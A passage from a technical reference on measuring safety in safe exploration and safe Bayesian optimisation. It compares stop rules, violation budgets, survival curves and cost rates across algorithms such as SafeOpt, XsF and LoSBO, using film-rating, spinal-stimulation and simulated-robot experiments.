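- Repeated trials count once, as before. Otherwise the cautious run would score 100% against the ten-decision set after trying only five different decisions.
- Safe decisions outside the reachable set do not count. Against the six-decision set, the bold run gets no credit for decision 7, which is the best of all. A study can list such finds separately.
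- The starting set is part of the reachable set, so trying decision 2 is worth 10% before any exploration has happened. If nothing else is reachable, a run scores 100% in its first round. Leaving the starting set out of both counts removes the free credit, but such runs then have no score at all.
- Either true or observed values can trigger the stop. If observed values count, noise alone can end a run. One that keeps repeating a decision one noise standard deviation above the threshold lasts about five rounds on average before the stop, although it never makes an unsafe choice.

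### Films and spinal stimulation

The first experiment used MovieLens-100k, a public dataset of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Each decision was a film, and its value was the user's rating, from 1 to 5. A recommendation was a violation if the user had rated the film below the mean of all ratings. Most users had rated only a small part of the list, so the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and they received that rating as feedback. Each run lasted up to 300 rounds.

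Sui and colleagues built the Gaussian process from a separate group of training users. They used matrix factorisation, a standard technique in recommender systems, to describe each film and each training user by 20 numbers, called latent factors. Multiplying a film's numbers by a user's matching numbers and adding the products predicts that user's rating of the film. They used the spread of these numbers among the training users as the prior for a new user. Each rating from the new user then gave information about their taste, and so about how they would rate all the other films.

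In the stop version, GP-UCB violated the threshold much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films than Safe-UCB because it expands its certified set more aggressively. In the non-stop version, GP-UCB sampled nearly the whole reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating and their ratings varied more. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made an unsafe recommendation, so stopping made little difference to them.

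GP-UCB failed quickly for one user, whose starting set was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had rated 5. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB each then recommended four films that scored above the threshold. GP-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black* and *A Close Shave* safely, but its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold and would have ended a run that stops at the first unsafe choice.

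Regret did not distinguish the algorithms on this dataset because it fell to zero within a few rounds for all of them. There are only five possible ratings, so many films can tie for the best. The *Return of the Jedi* user had already given the starting film the highest rating, so regret began at zero. Coverage was more informative here because it still differed between algorithms.

GP-UCB's near-complete coverage in the non-stop version was easy to achieve. The average user in the dataset had rated about 106 films, so 300 rounds of random recommendations without repeats would also have covered a typical user's whole list. Random recommendations would do very badly in the stop version. If half of a user's films were below the threshold, the first violation would come after about one safe film on average.

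The second experiment used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each decision was an electrode configuration, described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and anode, and its value was the resulting activity in the lower limb muscles. Poor configurations can hinder rehabilitation and are often painful, so the muscle activity had to stay above a threshold. The researchers fitted a squared exponential kernel to data from 351 stimulations with 126 distinct configurations, and again allowed 300 rounds.

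The results resembled those for films. GP-UCB violated the threshold rather quickly, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The two safe methods had very similar average responses over the configurations they tried, and both averages were clearly better than GP-UCB's. The 300-round horizon was also generous, because it was long enough to try each of the 126 recorded configurations twice.

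Both experiments set ε = 0, but the paper does not state which L defined the reachable sets or how many runs each average covers. L matters especially for the films, because a user may give a 5 and a 2 to two films with almost identical latent factors. An L large enough to allow for such jumps would mean that hardly any film's rating could show that another film is safe. The reachable set would then be tiny and easy to cover, whereas a smaller L might let unsafe films into it. The choice of L probably doesn't change how GP-UCB ranks against the safe methods, since GP-UCB failed so early, but it does affect the exact percentages.

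### A constant chance of violation

A simple model shows how strongly the first violation affects the score. Suppose every choice is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. A run makes at least k safe choices before its first violation only if its first k choices are all safe, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Adding these probabilities over T rounds gives the expected number of safe choices before the run stops:

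(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^T = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

With T = 300, this gives:

| Chance of violation per round, p | Expected safe choices before the stop | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 94 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 259 | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 296 | 3% |

At p = 0.05, 95% of an algorithm's choices are safe, but it makes only 19 on average before the first unsafe one. Extending the horizon beyond 300 choices would not help. At p = 0.001 the average is 259, but few runs are close to that average. About 74% of runs make all 300 choices safely, and the other 26% make about 142 safe choices on average before they stop. The average alone does not show that about a quarter of the runs ended in a violation, so studies should also report the share of runs that stopped early.

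These are upper limits on exploration, because a safe choice adds to coverage only if it is in the reachable set and has not been tried before. The chance of a violation probably also varies in practice, because a method like SafeOpt takes more risk when it tries decisions at the edge of its certified set than when it returns to familiar ones.

### Objections to the measure

The stop version combines caution and speed in one number, so very different algorithms can get the same score. Suppose 100 decisions are reachable and the horizon is 300 rounds. A fast algorithm finds a new reachable decision with every safe choice but has a 5% chance of a violation in each round, so on average it covers 19% of the reachable decisions before a violation stops it. A slow algorithm never makes an unsafe choice but finds a new reachable decision only about once every 16 rounds, so it also covers about 19%,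 though someone choosing an algorithm for patients would not regard the two as equal.

In the non-stop version, the slow algorithm stays at 19%, while the fast one can cover the whole set, with about 15 violations if it continues for all 300 rounds. This difference is the main reason to show the two versions side by side. If both figures are low, the algorithm explores slowly or gets stuck. If the non-stop figure is much higher than the stop figure, violations limited the algorithm's exploration.

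An unsafe trial also produces a measurement that the model can use. Trying decision 10 gives the bold run direct evidence of where the boundary lies, which a run with no violations never gets. The bold run's later exploration may depend on that evidence, so the gap between the two figures does not show what the algorithm would have explored if it had been luckier. If a real violation would destroy the equipment, the non-stop figure describes exploration that could happen only in a simulation. It then helps to explain the stop figure but cannot replace it.

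The stop version also treats all violations alike. With the mean rating at about 3.5, a film that the user rated 3 ends the run just as a film rated 1 does. This is reasonable if any violation would end the real experiment, as when a robot breaks. In other cases, since f is known, the experimenter can record how far below the threshold the last choice fell. This would distinguish an algorithm that usually stops just below the threshold from one with the same coverage that usually stops far below it.

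Changing the horizon can reverse the ranking. The fast algorithm above has p = 0.05, while a safer one has p = 0.001 but finds a new reachable decision in only a quarter of its safe choices. With 30 rounds, the fast algorithm covers about 15% of the 100 reachable decisions and the safer one about 7%. With 300 rounds, the fast algorithm covers 19% and the safer one 65%. The fast algorithm gains little from the extra rounds because most of its runs have already stopped by round 30.

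Plotting average coverage against the number of rounds deals with this, as long as stopped runs stay in the average at their last value. If they were dropped, the later part of the curve would cover only runs without a violation, and an unsafe algorithm would seem to improve. If a study needs a single number, the application should determine the horizon. The brain stimulation patients could sit through 30 trials, so a figure for 300 rounds would favour the wrong algorithm for them.

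The most direct objection for optimisation is that coverage increases with exploration whether or not the exploration helps to find the optimum. In the eleven-decision example, a run that tries decisions 0 to 6 covers 70% of the ten-decision set, and the best value it finds is 2.6. A run that tries only 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 covers 50% and finds the optimum, 2.9. Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE to avoid this kind of unnecessary exploration, so their algorithm would score lower on this measure for working as intended.

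For optimisation, reporting simple regret when the run stops, alongside coverage, solves this problem. The first run then has a regret of 0.3 and the second a regret of zero. Coverage is still useful when regret does not distinguish between algorithms, as with the films, or when the goal is to classify as safe everything reachable from the start, as in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022). Certified coverage fits that goal better than sampled coverage.

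### Later studies

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) used the stop rule to test the SafeMDP algorithm on a simulated Mars rover. The rover explored a 120 by 70 metre map of real terrain, divided into one-metre squares, and could move to any of the four neighbouring squares. It did not know the heights in advance, and climbing a slope steeper than 30° could damage it. The reachable set was stricter than SafeOpt's, because the rover also had to be able to drive to each square and back over safe ground.

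Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without a violation. This figure probably counts all squares that SafeMDP had certified as safe, including ones it had not measured, because 525 measurements could cover at most about 6% of the 8,400 squares on the map. Random exploration doesn't certify squares and can only be credited with those it has visited, so its coverage may not be directly comparable with SafeMDP's.

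The four baselines all explored much less, for different reasons:

- One ignored the slope limit, crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action.
- Random exploration also attempted an unsafe action, after exploring for a while.
- One obeyed the slope limit but did not check for a way back, and soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- One was safe but did not look for measurements that would expand the certified set, so it covered only a small part of the reachable area in the same number of iterations.

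The maps published with the results show these differences, but a single percentage would not. Even the stop and non-stop versions together could not distinguish the rover that got stuck from the one that explored slowly, because neither had a safety violation. The comparison also uses only one map and one starting position.

Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. Their formula then gives a confidence interval of μ ± 1.4σ, so under the model, a choice at the edge of the certified set has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. If every choice carried that risk, the rover would make about 12 safe choices on average before its first violation. It made no unsafe choices in all 525 iterations, so most of its choices must have been much safer than the interval alone would guarantee.

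Sui and colleagues themselves dropped the measure in the 2018 StageOpt paper. They plotted the size of the certified set and the best value found, without stopping at the first unsafe choice. A stop rule makes little difference when comparing two algorithms that almost never violate the threshold, and the measure becomes ordinary coverage. For one baseline, constrained expected improvement, they set the level of safety in advance. This method limits the chance of a violation only in each round, so they divided a total allowed probability of 0.1 across 100 rounds, or 0.001 per round. This limit made the baseline so conservative that it failed to find the optimum. Fixing the level of safety before comparing progress avoids the problem of ties, but it works only if the algorithm achieves the level it was set to.

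Stopping at the first violation makes no sense for methods that allow violations at a set rate. An algorithm that uses up a 10% allowance evenly makes about nine safe choices before its first violation, so it would score badly under a stop rule even though it stayed within its limit. Zhang et al. and Avery et al. both reused the MovieLens data, but compared the violation rate with its limit and reported how good the chosen films were. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) also reports safety and performance separately, using violation rates over five trials and regret curves. Its three safe-set methods had no violations, so a stop rule would not have affected them.

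Kim and colleagues also stopped runs at the first violation, but measured the best value found instead of coverage. One of their tests used a function with four peaks separated from one another by unsafe decisions, and gave each algorithm ten safe starting decisions and up to 100 evaluations. When runs continued after violations, an evolutionary algorithm with violation avoidance found better values than the Gaussian process methods. When the first violation ended the run, its results were extremely poor because it usually made an unsafe choice early. The best results then came from the versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB that certify decisions as safe using confidence intervals alone.

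Violation avoidance rejects a new candidate if the nearest decision already tried was unsafe, which helps to explain the collapse. Until the first violation, every decision in the run's history is safe, so the rule never rejects anything and the algorithm behaves just like an evolutionary algorithm with no safety feature. A run that ends at the first violation therefore ends before the rule can have any effect. Stopping there is a fair test if a single violation would be a disaster, but it doesn't measure how well the algorithm avoids a second one.

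## Safety budgets and the timing of violations

Not every application needs to end a run at its first violation. If each violation breaks one test device, a laboratory with five identical devices can continue after losing four. A more general stop rule gives each run a safety budget of B violations and ends the run at violation B + 1 or at the horizon, whichever comes first. In the laboratory example B = 4, and the stop rule in the last section is the case B = 0.

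If each choice is unsafe with probability p and there is no horizon, a run with a budget of B violations is expected to make (B + 1)(1 − p)/p safe choices before it ends. At p = 0.05, budgets of zero, one and four give 19, 38 and 95 safe choices. The budget hardly matters for a very cautious algorithm, because few of its runs contain any violation.

Most algorithms choose actions without considering their budget, so a run with a small budget is the beginning of the same run with a larger one. An experimenter can therefore simulate each run once without a limit and read off the results for every B. This doesn't work for an algorithm that plans around its budget, because its choices depend on B.

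### Zero, a few or no limit

A budget of zero violations suits harm that nobody can undo, such as a patient's seizure, while a small budget suits losses of money or time. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) describes an industrial drill whose operator might accept a few broken bits to learn how to drill faster.

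Violations in a simulator cause no harm, so work that ends there needs no limit on them. But researchers often use simulators to choose an algorithm for a real application, and those simulated runs should have the same budget as the application. For example, a simulated comparison meant to guide the treatment of patients needs B = 0.

### The same algorithms with and without a limit

Kim and colleagues ran six algorithms under a zero budget and under no limit. They tested SafeOpt and Safe-UCB with a Lipschitz constant, modified versions of both that certify decisions by confidence intervals alone, and two evolutionary algorithms, one with violation avoidance and one that ignored safety. The test functions were Sphere, which has a single smooth peak, and Styblinski-Tang, the four-peaked function from the last section. Each algorithm had 20 runs on each function, with up to 100 evaluations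 per run.

On Sphere, the modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB found better values than the originals when there was no limit on violations, but they also made more unsafe choices. Under a zero budget, the modified versions and the evolutionary algorithm with violation avoidance did worse than they had without a limit, because violations cut their runs short. Only the original SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still converged efficiently to the peak. However, they used a Lipschitz constant that the experimenters had calculated from the function itself, an advantage a real user would lack.

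On Styblinski-Tang, the same information hindered both algorithms. The function is much steeper at the edges of the search space than in the safe regions, so a constant valid everywhere made them extremely cautious, and they barely improved on their starting decisions. With no limit on violations, even the evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety found better values than the Gaussian process methods. As the last section described, a zero budget ended the violation-avoidance runs early, which left the modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB with the best results.

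Modified SafeOpt made no unsafe choices on Styblinski-Tang in the unlimited runs, so the zero budget cannot have affected it. It moved up the ranking only because other algorithms fell. It also tended to settle on a nearby peak instead of searching for the highest one. This makes it a sensible choice when treating a patient but a poor one in a simulator, where unsafe choices do no harm.

Kim and colleagues report rankings only for a budget of zero and for no limit. The order changes somewhere between the two, so neither ranking helps the laboratory with five devices. Because none of their six algorithms adjusts its choices to a budget, the results for B = 4 can be extracted from the unlimited runs.

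### Planning to spend a budget

An algorithm that accounts for its budget can take risks while it has violations to spare and become cautious as they run out. Marco and colleagues argue that methods designed for a zero budget, such as SafeOpt, waste any allowance they are given because they never leave the region connected to their starting set. In the fifteen-decision example, an algorithm allowed one violation could risk jumping past decision 10 to the optimum at decision 14. Methods that permit violations but ignore the budget may use it all up in the first few rounds.

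Their algorithm, failures-aware excursion search or XsF, models the objective and the safety functions with Gaussian processes. It scores each decision by how likely the objective is to cross the algorithm's current guess at the optimal value there, giving more weight to steep crossings. It also keeps a required probability of safety, ρ, which starts at 0.1. Each round then goes as follows:

1. If ρ is above 0.5, XsF considers only decisions whose probability of being safe is at least ρ and tries the one with the highest score.
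2. If ρ is 0.5 or lower, it multiplies each decision's score by its probability of being safe and tries the decision with the highest product, wherever it lies. This allows jumps into unknown regions but discourages a return to places that have already proved unsafe.
3. It then updates ρ according to what happened and how much of the budget remains.

For the update, XsF converts ρ to the corresponding point z on a standard normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With b violations and n rounds left, the new value is

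z + (2.33 − z)·F/b + (−2.33 − z)·b/(2n),

where F is 1 if the last decision was a violation and 0 if it was safe. A violation pushes ρ towards 0.99, and it pushes harder when fewer violations remain. The last term pulls ρ back towards 0.01, more strongly when the remaining budget is large for the number of rounds left.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the horizon is 100. A violation in round 1 raises ρ only from 0.10 to 0.18, so XsF keeps taking risks. If ρ is 0.10 with 50 rounds to go and a violation leaves two more in the budget, ρ jumps to 0.69 and XsF switches to cautious search. If the violation leaves only one, ρ jumps to 0.99. It then falls slowly if there are no more violations, and drops below 0.5 about 13 rounds before the end.

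Once the budget is gone, ρ stays at 0.99, but XsF can still exceed its budget. If each of 50 remaining rounds carried an independent 1% risk, there would be a 39% chance of at least one more violation, even if the model's probabilities were correct. XsF doesn't need a safe starting set, but it searches in the risky way until it finds a safe decision, so it is unsuitable where the first trial must be safe.

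Marco and colleagues compared XsF with two methods that ignore the budget: expected improvement with constraints (EIC), the baseline in the GoSafe experiment, and predictive entropy search with constraints (PESC), which favours measurements that reveal the most about the location of the best safe decision. All three had a budget of 10 violations and a horizon of 100 rounds, with 50 repetitions on each of two standard test functions. EIC and PESC stopped when they had used up the budget, one violation earlier than under the definition above. The table gives means and standard deviations, with safe trials as a percentage of the horizon.

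| Method | Regret, 6 variables | Safe trials, 6 variables | Regret, 10 variables | Safe trials, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIC | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 68 ± 30% | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 15 ± 3% |
| PESC | 0.14 ± 0.22 | 61 ± 29% | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 16 ± 5% |
| XsF | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 90 ± 16% | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 28 ± 7% |

XsF made its budget last longer in both cases. On the six-variable function, a 100-round run that uses all 10 violations can contain at most 90 safe trials. The ten-variable function was much harder. If XsF kept to its budget there, its average run lasted fewer than 40 rounds.

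The advantage in regret is less certain. On the six-variable function, XsF clearly beat EIC, but its lead over PESC is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. On the ten-variable function, all three methods were still far from the optimum. XsF also differs from the other methods in both how it scores decisions and how it spends the budget. The same scoring method had already beaten four standard methods on the six-variable function without any safety constraint, with a regret of 0.02 against 0.34 or more. Running XsF with a fixed ρ would show how much planning the budget adds.

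Marco and colleagues also ran two applied tests with smaller samples. In the first, which they repeated five times, the algorithms had 20 trials and five permitted violations to compress a neural network below 15 kB without losing accuracy. In the second, which they repeated ten times, the algorithms had 100 trials and 15 permitted violations to tune the controller of a simulated cart that balances a pole. On a real cart, someone would have to reset the equipment after a violation. XsF had the lowest regret in the first test and found the best controller in the second.

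### The first violation, and runs that never have one

The simplest measure of timing is the round of the first violation. Kim and colleagues mark it on their plots of individual runs, which makes early violations easy to see. Summarising it over many runs is harder, because some runs have no violation.

Suppose an algorithm is run 20 times for 100 rounds each. Seventeen runs have no violation, and the other three have their first at rounds 12, 40 and 75. The mean of these three numbers is about 42. It leaves out the algorithm's 17 best runs, so it wrongly suggests that the algorithm typically fails before the middle of a run. Statisticians call those 17 runs censored, meaning that their first violation, if they would ever have had one, would come at an unknown point after round 100.

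The mistake can reverse a comparison. If all 20 runs of a second algorithm fail at round 60, its mean failure time of 60 looks better than 42, even though none of its runs avoids a violation.

A survival curve avoids this by showing the share of runs that have had no violation up to each round. The first algorithm's curve starts at 100%, drops to 95% at round 12, 90% at round 40 and 85% at round 75, and stays there until the end. The second algorithm's curve stays at 100% until round 60, then drops to zero. The curves cross at round 60, so the second algorithm is safer for runs shorter than that.

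If a study needs one number, it can use the mean violation-free time within the horizon, which counts a run without a violation as 100 rounds. For the first algorithm this is

(11 + 39 + 74 + 17 × 100)/20 ≈ 91 rounds,

and for the second it is 59. It is the same quantity as the expected number of safe choices before the stop in the last section, and it depends on the horizon in the same way. A mean of 91 out of 100 says nothing about how the algorithm would behave in round 500. The median first violation is not available for the first algorithm at all, because fewer than half of its runs have failed. All one can say is that it lies beyond round 100.

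Runs may also end early for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a patient getting tired. Suppose five of the 17 violation-free runs had ended after round 50. By round 75, only 13 runs would have remained active and violation-free, and one of these then had a violation. The standard correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies the previous 90% by 12/13, so the curve ends at 83% instead of 85%. This is valid only if the runs that ended early were no closer to a violation than the others. If clinicians stopped them because the patients seemed to be getting worse, the estimate would be too optimistic.

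### Violations over the whole run

When a run can continue after a violation, its first violation is only part of the story. The cumulative violation curve shows the number of violations up to each round t:

N(t) = 1{f(x_1) < h} + … + 1{f(x_t) < h}.

On a plot of cumulative violations over time, a straight line means the algorithm is still making unsafe choices as often as at the start, while a curve that levels off means it has learned to avoid them. If the number of violations grows like √t, half of them occur in the first quarter of the run, but the curve keeps rising. Xiong and colleagues analyse the same kind of curve for the summed shortfall.

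A study can summarise the curve by its 90% point, the round by which 90% of a run's violations have occurred, expressed as a percentage of the run's length. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report this figure for KBSE, an algorithm that trains controllers for simulated robots. During training, KBSE also learns a function that bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. When this function indicates a violation, KBSE replaces the planned action with the nearest one predicted to be safe.

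The last column below follows from the 90% point. It compares the violation rate after that point with the rate before it.

| Task | Violations in training | 90% point | Later rate as a share of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 1% |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 3% |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 4% |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 12% |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 24% |
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 49% |
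| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 51% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations decrease significantly in the later stages of training. This fits the first three tasks well, but on the last two the violation rate only halved. If violations were spread evenly over a run, 90% of them would have occurred by 90% of the way through, and if the cumulative count grew as √t, by 81%. Reaching that point at 82% is therefore weak evidence of learning.

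The 90% point also does not measure the total number of violations. In the ant task, about 10,500 violations came after the 90% point, over 400 times as many as in the entire inverted pendulum task. Extra violations can even improve the figure. A run of 100 rounds with violations in rounds 2, 3 and 95 has a 90% point of 95%. If it also had a violation in every round from 4 to 30, its 90% point would fall to 28%, although the run would be much worse. The 90% point should therefore be reported with the number of violations.

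Majumdar and colleagues give no such figures for the algorithms they compare with KBSE. They say this is because those algorithms' problem formulations do not allow for a set probability of violation. But visits to unsafe states can be counted for any algorithm, and without these counts the table does not show whether KBSE trains more safely than the others.

### The cost rate of training

Reinforcement learning researchers often measure safety only after training, by testing the final controller. These tests can miss many violations that happened during training. KBSE's final controller for the ant task had an average cost of zero in tests, after more than 100,000 violations in training.

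In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed measuring safety over the whole of training with the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of steps. In their benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering dangerous areas or hitting fragile objects. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the cost rate is the violation rate per round introduced earlier, applied to every step of training.

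Ray and colleagues argue that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, so they count every cost, including costs within the limit that the robot must respect. They divide the total cost by the number of steps, which allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths and makes the limit easy to check. If episodes last 1,000 steps on average and the limit is a total cost of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average episode stayed within the limit.

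The cost rate, the number of violations divided by the number of training steps, has two weaknesses. First, a long training run can average away early harm. A robot that commits 1,000 violations in its first 10,000 steps has a cost rate of 10%, but if it then trains to a million steps without another violation, the rate falls to 0.1%. Second, the cost rate hides swings between very safe and very unsafe periods. A curve of cumulative violations over training shows both the early harm and the swings.

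Evaluating only the final controller can hide costs incurred during training. One comparison tested PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, against PPO-Lagrangian, which increases its penalty on costs while they exceed the limit. Averaged over 18 tasks with three random seeds each, the final PPO-Lagrangian controller's cost above the limit was only 2.6% of PPO's, but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of PPO's. Part of this difference comes from costs within the limit, which count towards the cost rate but not the excess. The rest comes from costs above the limit earlier in training.

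Many later benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final controller. Experimenters could often add the cost rate easily, since the environments already report costs at each step. Some newer benchmarks, such as *GUARD* (2023), build directly on Safety Gym.

### When early violations are a fair price

Two 100-round runs with the same number of violations can benefit from them differently, depending on when they occur. The algorithm can use what it learns from a violation in round 5 for the rest of the run, but after a violation in round 95 it has only five rounds left. Under a zero budget, an early violation is worse because the run ends at the first violation, so a violation in round 5 loses 95 rounds instead of five.

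Early violations are acceptable if people can repair the damage and the benefit lasts. Suppose a broken drill bit costs as much as a better setting saves on 50 holes. The savings then cover five broken bits after 250 holes, and a factory may drill thousands. In the GoSafe experiment on a real pendulum, EIC let the pole fall several times but found a good controller in far fewer rounds than GoSafe. The falls are worthwhile if resetting the pole takes a minute, but not if each one damages the motor.

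The algorithm also has to learn from its violations. It may fail early and learn nothing, as an evolutionary algorithm that ignores safety does. A curve of cumulative violations that levels off is some evidence of learning, but this can also happen because the algorithm has settled on one mediocre decision and stopped exploring. The best value found will show which has happened.

No such calculation can justify a seizure. Even when the harm is milder, it matters who bears it. A patient who puts up with some tingling in the first few trials benefits from the better setting afterwards. In a dose-finding trial with a different patient in each round, the early patients bear the harm for the benefit of later ones, so a falling violation rate does not help those treated first. Self-driving cars raise the same problem, since other road users would be harmed by the car's mistakes. OpenAI's stated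 aim is for such a car to learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

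## Choosing the test functions

Experimenters can compute regret, coverage and the number of true violations only if they know the true function, so most tests use functions that are generated or taken from a standard list. The choice of function can change a test's conclusion. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with its confidence multiplier fixed at 2, about 4% of runs on 100 random functions contained an unsafe choice, but on the worst of those functions almost 29% did.

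### Draws from the algorithm's own model

The easiest way to make a test function is to draw it from the Gaussian process that the algorithm assumes. The experimenter computes the covariance matrix K of the function's values on a grid of N decisions, factorises it as K = AAᵀ, draws a vector z of N independent standard normal numbers and sets f = Az. Sui and colleagues used such draws in SafeOpt's synthetic experiment.

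The kernel, its length scale and the noise level are then correct by construction, which makes these functions good for checking the theory and the code. If an algorithm's guarantee allows a violation in at most one run in ten, but 15% of a large number of runs contain one, the proof or the program has a mistake. But the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong, as it usually is in practice. To test this, the experimenter can draw the function from one process and give the algorithm another, as Zhang and colleagues did when they made the length scale three times too long.

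These draws also fit SafeOpt's theorem badly, because the theorem needs a bound on the RKHS norm of f. On a finite grid, the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f. For a draw f = Az, this equals zᵀz, a sum of N squared standard normal variables, which has mean N. A draw on a 50 × 50 grid has a norm of about √2500 = 50, and a draw on a 100 × 100 grid has a norm of about 100, although both look equally smooth. An algorithm that assumes a norm bound of 10 would have no guarantee on practically all of these draws.

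### Random functions with a fixed norm

To test the theorem on its own terms, an experimenter can build functions whose norm is known exactly. One method picks random centres x_1, …, x_M and random weights a_1, …, a_M and adds up kernels:

f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), with ‖f‖² = Σ Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

A function built from the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), with centres at 0 and 1 and weights of 1 and −0.5, has a squared norm of 1 + 0.25 − 0.61 = 0.64, so its norm is 0.80. Multiplying both weights by 12.5 gives a function with a norm of 10.

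Functions with the same norm can differ a great deal. A norm of 10 allows a single bump of height 10, or nine well-separated bumps of height 3.3. How the functions are generated matters too. For the squared exponential kernel, Fiedler and colleagues also combined functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The resulting functions look bumpier than sums of kernels, and SafeOpt with valid confidence bounds did slightly worse on them.

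### SafeOpt with a guessed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the confidence intervals without optimisation. They generated 100 functions on [−2, 2] with a norm of 10 and a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and checked whether the whole function lay within μ ± 2σ. On average, part of the function lay outside these bounds for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

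That standard deviation is close to the maximum of about 4,450, which would occur if each function failed on either all of its datasets or none. This is probably because all the measurements came from [0, 1]. Far from the data, the interval stays near ±2 whatever the measurements were, so a function that goes above 2 or below −2 there falls outside the interval on every dataset.

A broken interval leads to a violation only if SafeOpt uses it to certify an unsafe decision and then tries that decision. To see how often this happens, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, for 20 rounds per run. For each function, they set the threshold 0.2 standard deviations below its mean value and L 10% above its steepest slope.

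They compared the fixed multiplier with Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with a valid multiplier that a program can actually compute:

multiplier = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K_t/λ)/δ)).

B is the bound on the norm, R limits the size of the noise and δ was 0.01. The table also includes LoSBO, the paper's alternative to SafeOpt. Performance is the recommended decision's margin above the threshold, as a percentage of the best decision's margin.

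| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
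| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned at the start of this reference all come from the one function on which the fixed multiplier performed worst. They show what can happen, but their rate is not typical.

The guarantee allows at most 1% of runs on each function to contain a violation. With the norm bound set four times too low, 0.86% of runs across all functions contained one, but on the worst function the rate was more than 13%. Reporting only the average would have made the guarantee appear to hold.

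With the correct bound on the norm, there were no safety violations in a million runs. One drawback was that almost a third of those runs never left their starting point, and doubling the bound raised this to two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just choose a very large bound to be safe.

The starting points inflate the performance figures. Fiedler and colleagues drew them from the safe interval around the function's highest peak, so no run had to cross an unsafe region to reach the optimum. With B = 20, the overall figure was 76.7%. Even if every run that explored had reached 100%, the runs that never moved must have averaged at least 66%, so much of the measured performance came from the starting points.

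Fiedler and colleagues also object to ranking the fixed multiplier against the others on performance. Someone could find a multiplier that works by trial and error, but the failed trials would be safety violations, so the multiplier can't be tuned this way when no violations are allowed. Their test also kept the Lipschitz constant, which practitioners often drop, losing one of the checks on a bad interval.

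### Safety from a Lipschitz bound alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, keeps the Gaussian process for deciding what to try but not for deciding what is safe. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a trial of x_t returns y_t, it certifies every decision x with

y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

The true value at x_t is at least y_t − E, and the true value at x is lower by at most L·d(x_t, x), so every certified point is safe. In the one-contact example, the trial at 1 V returned 1.1, so with E = 0.6 the true value there is at least 0.5. With L = 3 per volt, LoSBO then certifies 1.2 V but not 1.4 V, as SafeOpt did.

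If L and E are valid, this guarantee holds in every run, not just with high probability. The multiplier then affects only exploration, so the user can tune it freely. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2, the value that caused SafeOpt's violations, and LoSBO had no violations.

In the LoSBO experiments, E is twice the true noise limit. LoSBO would still be safe with E equal to the limit, but a decision whose true value is just above the threshold could return a measurement below it and cause a needless emergency stop. The larger E rules this out.

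LoSBO has no valid E for normally distributed noise, because such noise has no upper limit. The comparison used uniform noise. LoSBO also works from single measurements, so repeating a trial expands the certified set only if the new reading is higher than the earlier ones. It has no exploration guarantee, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore on some functions, although they did not encounter one.

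The tests gave LoSBO an important advantage because L came from the true function. Real-β-SafeOpt received the same L and the true norm, so the comparison between the two was fair, but a real user would have neither the true function's L nor its norm.

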